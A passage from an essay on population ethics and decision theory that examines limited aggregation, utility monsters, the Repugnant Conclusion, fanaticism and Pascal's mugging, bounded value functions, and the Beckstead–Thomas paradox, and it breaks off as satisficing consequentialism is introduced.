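In most cases so far, everyone within a group has an equally strong claim. Tomlin shows that limited aggregation goes wrong when claims within a group differ in strength. The fourth part of Voorhoeve's account compares each claim with "the strongest competing claim", which could mean the strongest claim on the other side or the strongest one anywhere. Tomlin calls this the anchoring problem. The table adapts his cases to claims of 100, 60 and 30 and applies the half-strength rule.

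| What makes a claim count | Verdict at first | What we add | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half the strongest claim on the other side | Two 60s beat one 100 | One 30 to the 100's group, and a billion 30s to the 60s' group | The 100 and its single 30 win, by 130 to 120 |
| At least half the strongest claim on either side | Five 30s beat two 60s | One 100 to the 30s' group | The two 60s win, by 120 to 100 |
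| At least half the strongest claim on the other side, or as strong as another claim that counts | One 100 beats five 30s | One 30 to the 100's group | The five 30s win, by 150 to 130 |

In the first row, the billion people don't count because their claims compete with a claim of 100, but the single person on the other side does count because his claim competes only with claims of 60. People with equal claims therefore don't get equal consideration. Tomlin illustrates the second row with a lifeboat crew who are heading for the group of five when they learn that someone in that group is also dying. They speed up, but their ethics adviser tells them to turn around, because the dying person's claim has made the other five irrelevant and the group's claims now count for less in total. In the third row, someone dies because a person with a minor complaint joined their group.

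Voorhoeve's appeal to respect doesn't work in the lifeboat case. On his view, it would be disrespectful to let someone die to spare others a minor harm. But here the dying person would be saved along with the people who have minor complaints, so it is hard to see how turning away from all of them shows respect. Tomlin suspects that no rule can both treat equal claims equally and guarantee that adding a person never makes a group less worth saving. He says he was prepared to accept limited aggregation until he worked out these cases.

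A more promising version, developed by Victor Tadros, matches claims in stages. We first ask whether enough relevant claims on the other side match the strongest claim, then do the same for the next strongest, and so on. In the first row, the two 60s match the 100, which leaves a billion 30s against one, so the larger group wins. In the lifeboat case, the 60s again match the 100, so the original group wins because of the five 30s. A drawback is that once the deaths on each side match, one person's headache could settle which of two large groups lives, which Kamm's sore-throat case was meant to exclude. Still, letting a headache break a tie seems much less bad than turning the lifeboat around. Mann also defends Voorhoeve's version against Tomlin's charge that its logic is faulty.

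Tomlin raises a further problem about budgets. A hospital with a million dollars can divide the money among patients with different conditions. Suppose it can save a dying patient very cheaply. It also has some patients with severe impairments, which are extremely expensive to treat, and a great many with mild impairments, which are cheap to treat. If we compare every claim with the strongest one, the mild impairments don't count, and the rest of the money goes to the patients with severe impairments. But the hospital is saving the dying patient anyway, so that patient's claim gives it no reason to ignore the mild cases. It could settle the dying patient's claim first and then compare the others, but Tomlin finds it unclear how much of the budget should be constrained by respect for a patient the hospital decides not to save.

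### Repeated choices

Horton's *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) argues from risk that no version of limited aggregation can be adequate. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* sets out the argument in steps. Suppose you can cure someone's headache by snapping your fingers, but there is a one-in-N chance that somebody else will die as a result, where N is a vast number. You should surely snap, since people take larger risks when they drive to buy a friend some aspirin.

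Suppose you walk down a corridor with N buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives another person one ticket in a lottery with N tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket will die. Each press seems just like snapping your fingers, so you should press every button. But if you press them all, you cure N headaches and kill one person for certain, and limited aggregationists think that no number of headaches can justify a death.

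Wu shows that the same trouble arises even when there is no risk. He assumes that 20 arms outweigh one life and 20 fingers outweigh one arm, but that no number of fingers outweighs a life. In his example, you know that you will face three choices about people on different islands.

| Day | Options | Limited aggregation favours |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives or 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms or 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
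| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers or 1 life | 1 life |

By Wednesday evening, you have saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. The opposite choices would have saved two lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers, twice as many of each.

Wu defends limited aggregation by arguing that choices can each be sensible without forming a sensible series. In one of his examples, you have no preference between tea and coffee, even if one of them comes with a dollar. You could then take tea over coffee with a dollar on Monday and coffee over tea with a dollar on Tuesday, and end up two dollars poorer for nothing. In another, it seems wrong to refuse one extra second of pain that would spare a hundred people an hour of it, but permissible to refuse decades of such seconds. Wu says that 20,000 of these seconds add up to about five and a half decades, but they add up to about five and a half hours. Reaching 55 years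 would take about 1.7 billion choices, which would spare some 174 billion people an hour of pain each. Many people would still think you could refuse, but this is less obvious than Wu suggests.

Wu says we must decide whether to judge each choice by its own effects or to plan the whole series. Each of the three choices was right if we judge it by its own effects. But Horton objects that if you could save either whole set at once on Monday, you would have to save the larger one, and it seems absurd that spreading the same rescue over three days should change the answer. If we plan the series, we should save the two lives on Monday. But then a rescuer with a weak heart, who might die before Tuesday, would have to know their life expectancy before deciding whom to save on Monday.

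Wu points out that each objection supports the other approach, so a defender can pick one approach and reject the objection to it. Planning seems better, since it is hard to defend knowingly saving half as many people from every kind of harm. But planning only helps when we know which choices are coming. Horton also presents a related dilemma, in which limited aggregation either gives verdicts like the one about the billion people in Tomlin's case or allows two losing groups to win once combined, as in the islands case. Hart (2024) argues in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that this is neither fatal nor a true dilemma.

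A puzzle from Kowalczyk (2024), in *A New Puzzle for Limited Aggregation*, is harder to answer by planning, because there is only one rescue. Three ships carry one passenger, 1,000 passengers and a million passengers, and the larger the ship, the less serious the harm each passenger faces. The ships are about to break down near three islands. One ship will end up at the island nearest to you, one at an island slightly further away, and one out of reach. They sail in a fixed circular order, so there are only three possible arrangements:

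| Nearer island | Further island | Limited aggregation favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 passenger | 1,000 passengers | The further island |
| 1,000 passengers | A million passengers | The further island |
| A million passengers | 1 passenger | The further island |

You should therefore go to the further island whichever arrangement turns up. Yet if the three arrangements are equally likely, everyone has a one-in-three chance of rescue whether you always go to the nearer island or always to the further one. Those you rescue from the further island also suffer a stressful delay, so before the ships break down, every passenger would want you to go to the nearer one. A limited aggregationist could follow their wishes, but would then be doing something that would be wrong if they knew which arrangement had come about, whichever it was.

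### Why this limit helps the utility monster

Even if these problems have solutions, limited aggregation doesn't stop Nozick's monster, and it can favour the monster in cases where utilitarianism wouldn't. Suppose a resource could give the monster 1,000 points of wellbeing or give one point each to 2,000 people. A utilitarian would give it to the people, because they would gain 2,000 points in total. But if we measure claims by the size of the benefit, the half-strength rule excludes the people's claims, just as it excludes the football fans' claims against Jones, and the monster would get the resource even if it were competing with two billion people.

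Limited aggregation also makes the monster much easier to imagine, because its life no longer has to be millions of times better than ours, as Parfit thought it must be. Suppose eight billion starving people each have a claim of 100 to a loaf of bread, and the monster has a claim of 201 to all the loaves together. None of the people's claims reaches half of 201, so the monster gets everything, even though the people would lose about four billion times as much in total. A defender could insist on dividing the bread one loaf at a time, so that the monster would gain almost nothing from each loaf and the people would win every time. The verdict then depends on whether we make one large choice or billions of small ones, which is the difficulty Wu and Horton raised.

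Voorhoeve's own test of relevance does better than a fixed ratio. I may surely keep the loaf that saves my life, even if a stranger would gain more than twice as much from it, so each starving person's claim is relevant. Together, these claims easily defeat a claim of 201. But the test only allows their claims to be added together, so a monster with a claim larger than the total would still win, as it does under utilitarianism. The test also still excludes small losses, so the monster could take a little from each of any number of people.

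Voorhoeve also treats claims as stronger when their holders are worse off, but neither the size of the gain nor the holder's need has absolute priority. A large enough gain can therefore give even a very happy monster the strongest claim. Preventing this requires that claims stop getting stronger once the gain reaches a certain size.

The prioritarian formula −exp(−w/10) has this effect. If we measure a claim by how much the formula's value rises, a monster already at 50 can never have a claim above 0.0067, whereas someone at zero who would gain a single point has a claim of 0.095. Fifteen such monsters could outweigh that person if we added up the claims, but no number of them could under the half-strength rule. This is the one place where limited aggregation clearly helps, because it stops a large group of happy monsters as well as a single one. The drawback is that we could never justify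 withholding one point from a person at zero to improve the lives of people at 50, however many they are and however much they would gain.

Monsters in agony do better under this measure. A being at −100 that would gain a hundredth of a point has a claim of about 22. The combined claims of 232 people at zero who would each gain one point would outweigh it, but under the half-strength rule no number of them would. Limiting the formula at both ends doesn't solve this. On the curve w/(1 + |w|), if claims are added, no benefit to one being could justify reducing four people from 1 to 0. But each of the four has a claim of only 0.5, and a being lifted from terrible agony to great happiness could have a claim of nearly 2. Under the half-strength rule, the four people's claims would therefore not count, however many others like them there were.

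We could instead measure a claim by how its holder compares with others. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, argues that sceptics about aggregation should be egalitarians. If a happy monster's claim weakens as it gets further ahead of everyone else, and weakens faster than its gains grow, the monster will eventually lose its advantage. A miserable monster would still come first. Or we could measure each claim as a share of what the being could gain or lose over its whole life. The monster's claim to its life would then be no stronger than ours, but an insect's claim to its life might be as strong as ours.

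The simplest way to stop a single monster, whether happy or in agony, is to cap the strength of its claims at that of an ordinary person's claim to life. If that is 100, the monster never has a claim above 100, and two people facing death would outweigh it. It could still outweigh any number of headaches, as Jones can. The cap has a serious drawback, because a being that really did suffer a million times more than any human would get no more weight than one person facing death. It also wouldn't stop a large group of monsters from outnumbering us. The cap would stop a single monster from taking people's lives even if we added up every claim, so this protection comes from the upper bound rather than from any rule about which claims are relevant.

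## Huge populations, tiny probabilities and an upper bound on value

Even if each individual's claim is capped, total value has no limit, and two well-known objections to maximising depend on this. In one, a vast number of barely good lives outweighs billions of excellent ones. In the other, a tiny chance of something enormously good outweighs a good that is certain. Putting an upper bound on total value answers the second objection but doesn't, by itself, answer the first.

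### Muzak and potatoes

Parfit's second utility monster is an enormous population. He compares two outcomes, A and Z. In A, ten billion people have excellent lives. In Z, far more people have lives barely worth living. They never suffer, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes". If each life in A contains 100 units of wellbeing and each life in Z contains one, A contains a trillion units, and Z contains more if it has more than a trillion people.

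Anyone who ranks outcomes by total wellbeing must therefore accept what Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of, say, ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living.

We couldn't produce Z in practice. Parfit points out that making a life barely worth living takes a lot of resources, and those resources add nothing to the total. Suppose a person with x times the resources needed for subsistence has a wellbeing of ln(x). For a fixed stock of resources, the total is then greatest when everyone has about 2.7 times subsistence. That world would have about 37 times as many people as one where everyone has 100 times subsistence. Each person would have 1 unit of wellbeing instead of 4.6, and the total would be eight times as large. This is less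 extreme than Z, but people would still be much poorer. Parfit doesn't accept practical impossibility as a defence anyway.

Parfit also argues for a similar result without assuming that total wellbeing is all that matters, in what he calls the Mere Addition Paradox. The problem may therefore not lie in adding up wellbeing. The numbers here are only illustrative.

| Outcome | Who exists |
|---|---|
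| A | 10 billion people at 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion people at 100, and 10 billion others at 50 |
| B | 20 billion people at 80 |

A+ doesn't seem worse than A. The extra people have good lives, their existence harms nobody, and the inequality isn't the result of injustice, because the two groups live on opposite sides of an ocean that nobody has crossed. B seems better than A+, since the worse-off half gain 30 units each and the others lose only 20. Most people think B is worse than A, but it can't be if B is better than A+ and A+ is no worse than A.

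In a stronger version, the existing people also become slightly better off whenever others are added, so every step looks like an improvement. If each round doubles the population and leaves everyone with 80 per cent of the previous level, after 21 rounds there are 21 quadrillion people with less than one unit each.

Parfit's tentative answer is perfectionism, the view that losing one of the best things in life can make an outcome worse even if people gain a great deal overall. Perfectionists reject the step towards Z at which the world loses Mozart's music. Parfit admits that the view sometimes seems crazy to him. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak, so it is hard to say why one loss should outweigh any amount of what is almost as good. But perfectionism helps explain the reaction to Z, since Parfit finds Z less repugnant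 if each person has one of the best experiences once in their life, even though the lives are still barely worth living overall.

Another answer is to stop counting people who might never exist. Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026) argues that the classical utilitarians cared about the existing population and the children who would actually be born, but not about hypothetical extra people who might raise the total. This removes the reason to create Z. But Parfit also describes an outcome in which the extra people are tortured throughout their lives and would kill themselves if they could. Nearly everyone thinks it would be bad to create these people, even though they are just as hypothetical as the happy ones. A defender could count possible misery but not possible happiness, which fits many people's judgements but needs a separate justification.

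### The same choice within one life

The conflict between quality and quantity can also arise within a single life. The economist Tyler Cowen called this "Methuselah's Paradox" in *Normative population theory* (1989). A person may prefer a shorter, more intense life to a very long one that contains more wellbeing in total. For example, 200 years at 100 units of wellbeing a year come to 20,000 units, and a life at a hundredth of a unit a year would exceed that total after two million years.

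Parfit describes a similar choice between a Century of Ecstasy and a Drab Eternity of muzak and potatoes. He would choose the century, and he thinks no amount of the value in the drab life could be as good for him.

The usual complaints about the Repugnant Conclusion don't apply to this comparison, because nobody is sacrificed for anyone else and there is no question about whether possible people count. If it is reasonable to choose the century, then adding up units can go wrong even within one life. Cowen uses the comparison to propose judging populations by what an individual would choose if they had to live through every life in turn. Someone who prefers the century would presumably prefer A to Z on this test. But a person living through all the lives in Z might get bored, whereas each of its inhabitants lives only once.

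### Paying the mugger

If value has no upper limit, maximising expected value, the usual rule for handling risk, leads to fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of V (and otherwise nothing) is better than v for certain. Under the expected value rule, any V above v/ε is enough.

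Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000, who could buy bednets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The research has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives to exist. Even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the research has the greater expected value. Choosing a different theory of what makes outcomes good usually doesn't avoid this kind of result. Wilkinson points out that prioritarianism, average utilitarianism and even maximin can all lead to fanatical verdicts when combined with expected value, since each sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be.

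Pascal's mugging is a case of the same kind. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name, and Nick Bostrom wrote a version as a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until Pascal gives in for 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. One objection is that larger promises are less credible. This objection works if the probability falls at least as fast as the reward grows, but someone who maximises expected value then has to estimate probabilities far too small to measure.

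### Double or nothing with the Earth

A fanatical verdict can start from a gamble with nearly even odds. In January 2022, Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and described himself as a fairly pure utilitarian, for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. Cowen offered him a bet with a 51 per cent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would then keep playing, double or nothing.

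Bankman-Fried wanted to be sure the two Earths wouldn't interact, since people from one might have colonised the other anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know the offer was genuine. Setting those worries aside, he accepted. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
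| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | about 6 in 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

Cowen suggested that this strategy would end in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence". That outcome is possible after any fixed number of rounds, but someone who maximises expected value never has a reason to stop, and someone who never stops is certain to lose everything.

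The remark came up again at Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March 2024. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) relayed a court reporter's post in which Judge Kaplan described him as willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth. He was sentenced to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). The case isn't much of an argument against maximising expected value, because the judge also said that the money wasn't Bankman-Fried's to use, and spending other people's money without permission would have been wrong even if the investments had been perfectly safe.

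### A ceiling on value

A bounded value function prevents these results by making each addition to total wellbeing count for less than the last, so that value approaches a ceiling but never reaches it. A simple example is

V = B(1 − exp(−W/B)),

where W is the total wellbeing in the world, V is the value of that world and B is the ceiling. With B = 100, the function behaves like this:

| Total wellbeing, W | Value, V | Value added per further unit of wellbeing |
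|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 63.2 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 86.5 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 99.995 | 0.00005 |

When W is small, this is almost the same as adding up wellbeing. But if we start from zero, a 1 per cent chance of any prize, however large, is worth at most 1, so a certain gain of slightly more than one unit of wellbeing is better. A one-in-a-trillion chance is worth at most a ten-billionth, so Pascal would usually do better to keep his wallet.

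The function also stops a player from accepting the double-or-nothing bet indefinitely. Doubling W multiplies V by 1 + exp(−W/B), which is always less than 2. A 51 per cent chance of doubling is worth taking only if this factor is more than 1/0.51. With a ceiling of 100, that requires W to be below about 4, so a player who starts with very little will take the bet a few times and then stop.

The ceiling alone, however, doesn't prevent the Repugnant Conclusion. V always rises when W does, so if Z has more total wellbeing than A, it also has more value. For the same reason, Nozick's monster still gets everything when outcomes are certain. The ceiling changes how we should treat risk, but it doesn't change the ranking of outcomes that are certain.

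The upper bound changes that ranking only if something besides total wellbeing has value. Suppose A has 500 units of wellbeing and a flourishing culture worth a further 50 points of value. A then scores 149.3, while Z, which has no such culture, can't score more than 100 however many people it contains. Giving 50 points to a fair distribution would likewise rank it above favouring the monster, provided that the fair distribution already achieves a high total. If sharing fairly would produce only 5 units of wellbeing and favouring the monster would produce 500, favouring the monster would still score higher, by 99.3 to 54.9.

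Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, proves that any solution of this kind has a cost. He lists four conditions that seem reasonable for a theory of how good outcomes are:

1. It can rank all outcomes.
2. More total wellbeing always makes an outcome better in at least one respect.
3. No single value can outweigh all the others just because there is enough of it.
4. No value becomes negligible at the margin, however much of it there already is.

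No theory can satisfy all four conditions. As more and more wellbeing is added to a world without culture, dignity or justice, either the wellbeing eventually outweighs everything that is missing, which breaks the third condition, or further wellbeing eventually makes almost no difference, which breaks the fourth. A theory that puts an upper bound on the value of wellbeing breaks the fourth condition.

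### What the ceiling costs

At W = 500, the world has a value of 99.3. A gamble with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything can be worth at most 99, even if the other 99 per cent leads to the best future anyone could imagine, so it is never worth taking. In fact, no gain at all could justify a risk above 0.67 per cent. Many people would welcome this caution when the survival of humanity is at stake. But an example in Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, makes it look less like prudence. A fair coin decides your future:

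| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | One hour of misery |
| Second | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | One hour and one second of misery |

If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already very close to the upper bound, the extra years are worth less than avoiding one second of misery, so the first option is better. The probabilities here are ordinary, and the extra years come with only that one second of misery.

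With an upper bound, the value of creating or improving lives also depends on lives far away or long ago. If nobody else ever existed, lives with 10 units of wellbeing would add 9.5 to the value of the world. If distant galaxies already contained 500 units, the same lives would add only 0.064. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible. Greatly improving the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would surely not be trivial just because many wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies.

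The exponential formula is less vulnerable than it seems. A fixed amount of distant wellbeing reduces the value of every local option by the same factor, so it doesn't change which option is best unless we are weighing wellbeing against something else, such as culture. But only straight lines and exponential curves have this property, and neither kind can have both a ceiling and a floor. The exponential formula also gives strange results when we are unsure how good the rest of the world is. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was good too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. Suppose total wellbeing is 1,200 if the histories are true and 100 if they are false, and the chance that they are false is one in a thousand. One policy would give people 10 units if the histories are true, and another would give them one unit if the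 histories are false. With a ceiling of 100, the second policy has about six times the expected value, so the formula favours planning for an unlikely possibility, which it was supposed to prevent.

Suffering causes the most serious difficulty. Like the prioritarian curve of the same shape, the formula has no lower bound and is extremely steep below zero. A world with W = −500 has a value of about −14,700, so even a 1 per cent chance of it is worse than losing the best possible world for certain. The mugger could therefore switch from promises to threats. In one of Yudkowsky's versions, he threatens to simulate and kill an enormous number of people.

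If we add a lower bound by using the same curve upside down for negative totals, the first 100 units of suffering lower the value of the world by 63, but going from 500 units to 1,000 lowers it by only 0.67. In a world that was already terrible, a new atrocity that doubled the suffering would hardly matter. We would also have to accept a 99 per cent chance of multiplying the suffering by any amount in return for a 1 per cent chance of ending it. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower bound, because additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

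A third possibility is to keep the upper bound but use a straight line below zero. Each victim then counts as much as the last, but a large enough threat can outweigh anything. No curve can count every victim equally and also limit how bad suffering can be. Allowing limitless threats seems less objectionable than treating later victims as nearly worthless, but it leaves half of the original problem unsolved.

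### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas argue that problems like these would arise under other formulas too, and they begin with a story. You are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent, and you accept. He then offers a hundred years at a slightly lower probability, and so on, with each trade multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

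| Trades accepted | Years of life | Chance of getting them | Expected years | Expected value with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 9.99 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 99.8 | 63.1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 997 | 99.7 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 9,960 | 99.6 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in 10²² | about 10⁴⁹˒⁹⁷⁸ | almost 0 |

Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them you are practically certain to die that night. On the bounded function, with years of life in place of W, you should stop after the third trade. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

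- *Recklessness:* for any finite payoff and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite payoff such that having that probability of getting it is better than having the original payoff for certain. This is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- *Timidity:* there are cases in which no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability, and this is true however strictly we define "slight".
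- *Non-transitivity:* A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If timidity is false, some larger payoff always makes up for a slight fall in probability. A finite series of such trades takes us from a certain payoff to a larger one with as small a probability as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the last option is better than the first, so recklessness follows. Under the expected value rule, a theory is timid exactly when value has an upper bound and reckless exactly when it doesn't.

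Risk aversion does not easily solve the problem. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that gives extra weight to bad outcomes by transforming probabilities before multiplying them by values. If it squares the probabilities, for example, a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion. This makes long shots less attractive, but a prize a million times larger makes up for it, so the theory is still reckless unless the value of outcomes has an upper bound.

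Beckstead and Thomas also use a raffle to challenge timid theories. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone will draw the golden ticket, which activates a machine that saves 1,000 lives. We can modify the machine to save 10,000, but with a 1 per cent chance that it fails and saves only 999. That is surely an improvement. We could then raise the first number to 100,000 and lower the second to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives if it works and nobody if it fails. A timid theory may imply that this is no better than the original machine, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. Yet each change multiplied the number of lives saved by ten in 99 cases out of 100 and reduced it by one in the other case.

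Reckless theories have trouble with the St Petersburg gamble, which gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, but the actual winnings are always finite. Whatever a reckless agent wins, they would rather swap it for a new ticket, even though the new ticket is no better than the old one was. Beckstead and Thomas prove that similar gambles exist for every reckless theory on which an option is at least as good as another if it would turn out at least as well whatever happened.

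Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinite payoffs. If a tiny chance of a sufficiently long life is better than any certain lifespan, then a tiny chance of living for ever must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that nothing of infinite value is possible. They could build a utopia, but they spend nearly all their resources on research into infinite payoffs, and they won't stop unless they become certain that it will fail.

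The cycles in limited aggregation illustrate what giving up transitivity involves. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give it up, but they think readers can fairly become more confident in that option, since they offer new objections only to the other two.

### Accepting the long shot

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism, and he doubts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1 in a million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss. These studies are good evidence that people handle small probabilities badly. But they don't show which way people err in the case of the mugger, and refusing to insure is a mistake on nearly every theory, including the timid ones.

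He also argues from a principle he calls Scale Independence. If one gamble is at least as good as another, multiplying all the values in both by the same number shouldn't change that. The bounded function violates this. With a ceiling of 100, a 90 per cent chance of 2 units of wellbeing is better than one unit for certain, by 1.78 to 0.995. Multiply everything by 300, and the certain option is better, by 95.0 to 89.8. Wilkinson thinks this reversal makes no sense for moral value, as opposed to money or apples, because one more unit of value is by definition always worth one unit. A defender of the ceiling can reply that these are units of wellbeing, and that the dispute is about whether moral value rises in proportion to wellbeing. Wilkinson assumes that it does. His argument therefore has most force against people who agree that twice as many happy lives are twice as good but still refuse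 the gamble.

His most original argument, the Indology Objection, uses ignorance about the past. Suppose someone prefers a certain gain of v to a probability ε of any gain, however large. They don't know how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, and nothing they do will change it. For any target for the total value of the world, the certain gain raises the total to the target only if it would otherwise fall short by v or less. The gamble can make up a much larger shortfall, but only with probability ε. If the possible values of the past are spread widely enough and the prize is large enough, then whatever the target, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching it. It is then very hard to deny that the gamble is better.

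But suppose this person first spends years studying the Indus Valley and learns exactly how good life there was. If known facts about the past don't affect which option is better, they will then prefer the certain gain, whatever they find. They know this in advance, yet they must prefer the gamble until they do the research. If such facts do affect the choice, the problem is instead that what the person should do today depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

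The required uncertainty is very large. In Wilkinson's example, the possible values span a range of at least about v/ε, so if the certain gain is one life and the chance is one in a billion, the uncertainty must be on the scale of a billion lives. Uncertainty that large is far-fetched for the Indus Valley but not for the whole universe. Wilkinson cites Christian Tarsney's argument that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is large enough for many gambles with a probability of at least one in a billion. If this is right, people who reject fanaticism will still have to take many bets that look fanatical.

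Wilkinson's response to the philosopher Bradley Monton is less convincing. Monton argues that maximising expected value is a sensible policy over a very long run, but that each of us lives only once. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so if all of them accept long shots, some will succeed. This requires the gambles to be independent. Everyone who donates to positronium research is betting on the same fact about the structure of the universe, so if one donor is wrong, they all are. And in the double-or-nothing game, a single loss ends the series.

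### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Monton would rather treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The idea goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. If we ignore every outcome with a probability below, say, one in a million, Pascal keeps his wallet and the donor buys bednets. This doesn't require any limit on how good or bad the world can be, so every life and every victim can count equally.

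The main objection is that an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. Suppose the devil offers an even chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in billions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If we ignore all of them, the offer is worth nothing, which is plainly wrong. And if every possible outcome has a probability below the threshold, it isn't clear what ignoring them all would mean.

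Beckstead and Thomas repair the proposal with tail discounting, which orders outcomes from worst to best and sets aside only the extremes. If the threshold is one in a million, we leave out the worst millionth and the best millionth of the possibilities, compare the expected value of what remains, and use the extremes only to break ties. Dividing an outcome into finer descriptions no longer matters, because the descriptions stay next to each other in the ordering.

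The threshold is still a problem. A chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives just below it is no better than a chance of saving one life just above it, however close the two probabilities are. Above the threshold, tail discounting is as fanatical as before. If the threshold is 0.00001, then for any certain good, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize is better, and this long shot hardly seems more sensible than one with a probability of 0.00001. Beckstead and Thomas mention that a vague threshold might help, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable.

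The proposal also does not stop Bankman-Fried's game. Someone who ignores chances below 1 per cent would refuse seven rounds offered as a package, because the chance of surviving them all is only 0.9 per cent. But if the rounds are offered one at a time, each has a 51 per cent chance of success, so this person accepts every one and almost certainly loses everything. A ceiling on value works better because, as the player's holdings approach it, another win would add too little to justify the risk of losing everything.

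The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends ignoring small probabilities on practical grounds. People can't calculate probabilities exactly, so a rule that lets us ignore outcomes with zero probability must allow some margin of error. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore outcomes with a probability below ε, we may also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them. Smith can fairly answer that practical rules, such as speed limits, often need a cut-off that nobody can justify exactly. But that supports ignoring tiny probabilities as a way of making decisions, not as an account of which option is better.

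### When we aren't sure there is a ceiling

Even someone who finds a bounded view most plausible should probably give some weight to the possibility that value has no limit. Beckstead and Thomas show that this may be enough to make them reckless. Suppose they treat uncertainty about ethics like any other uncertainty and maximise expected utility, giving positive weight to each theory they take seriously. By the theorem that Harsanyi used to combine the interests of different people, their overall ranking must then be a weighted sum of the theories' rankings. With a weight of 99 per cent on the bounded function and 1 per cent on simple addition, for example, they would maximise the expected value of

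0.99V + 0.01W.

The sum has no limit because W has none, even though V can't rise above 100. A one-in-a-million chance of a trillion units of wellbeing adds 10,000 to the sum, far more than the bounded theory could add, so the mugger only has to raise his offer a little further.

We could take this as a reason to accept recklessness or as an objection to this way of treating moral uncertainty. The second response seems better, since otherwise anyone with the slightest doubt would have to follow whichever theory has the highest stakes. One alternative is to act on the theory we think most likely to be true, but this gives no weight to a theory that is only slightly less likely.

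The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas. He thinks we can stop using formal decision theory where it leads to paradoxes or bad results, just as people did without it for almost all of history. On this view, you can refuse the devil's last ticket without saying which of the earlier trades was a mistake. Cowen would call this a surrender, because it gives up on ranking all outcomes. Schwitzgebel's approach is reasonable for devils and muggers, whose offers nobody has to evaluate precisely. It is less helpful to a donor who has to spend the $2,000 on either bednets or speculative research and needs some way to decide how small a chance is too small.

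## Satisficing: doing enough good rather than the most

Satisficing consequentialists limit what people have to do. They don't need to change how good outcomes are, as a ceiling on value does, or which claims count, as limited aggregation does. The American philosopher Michael Slote proposed this approach in a 1984 symposium called "Satisficing Consequentialism". He argued that an act can be right because its consequences are good enough, even if the agent could have produced better ones.

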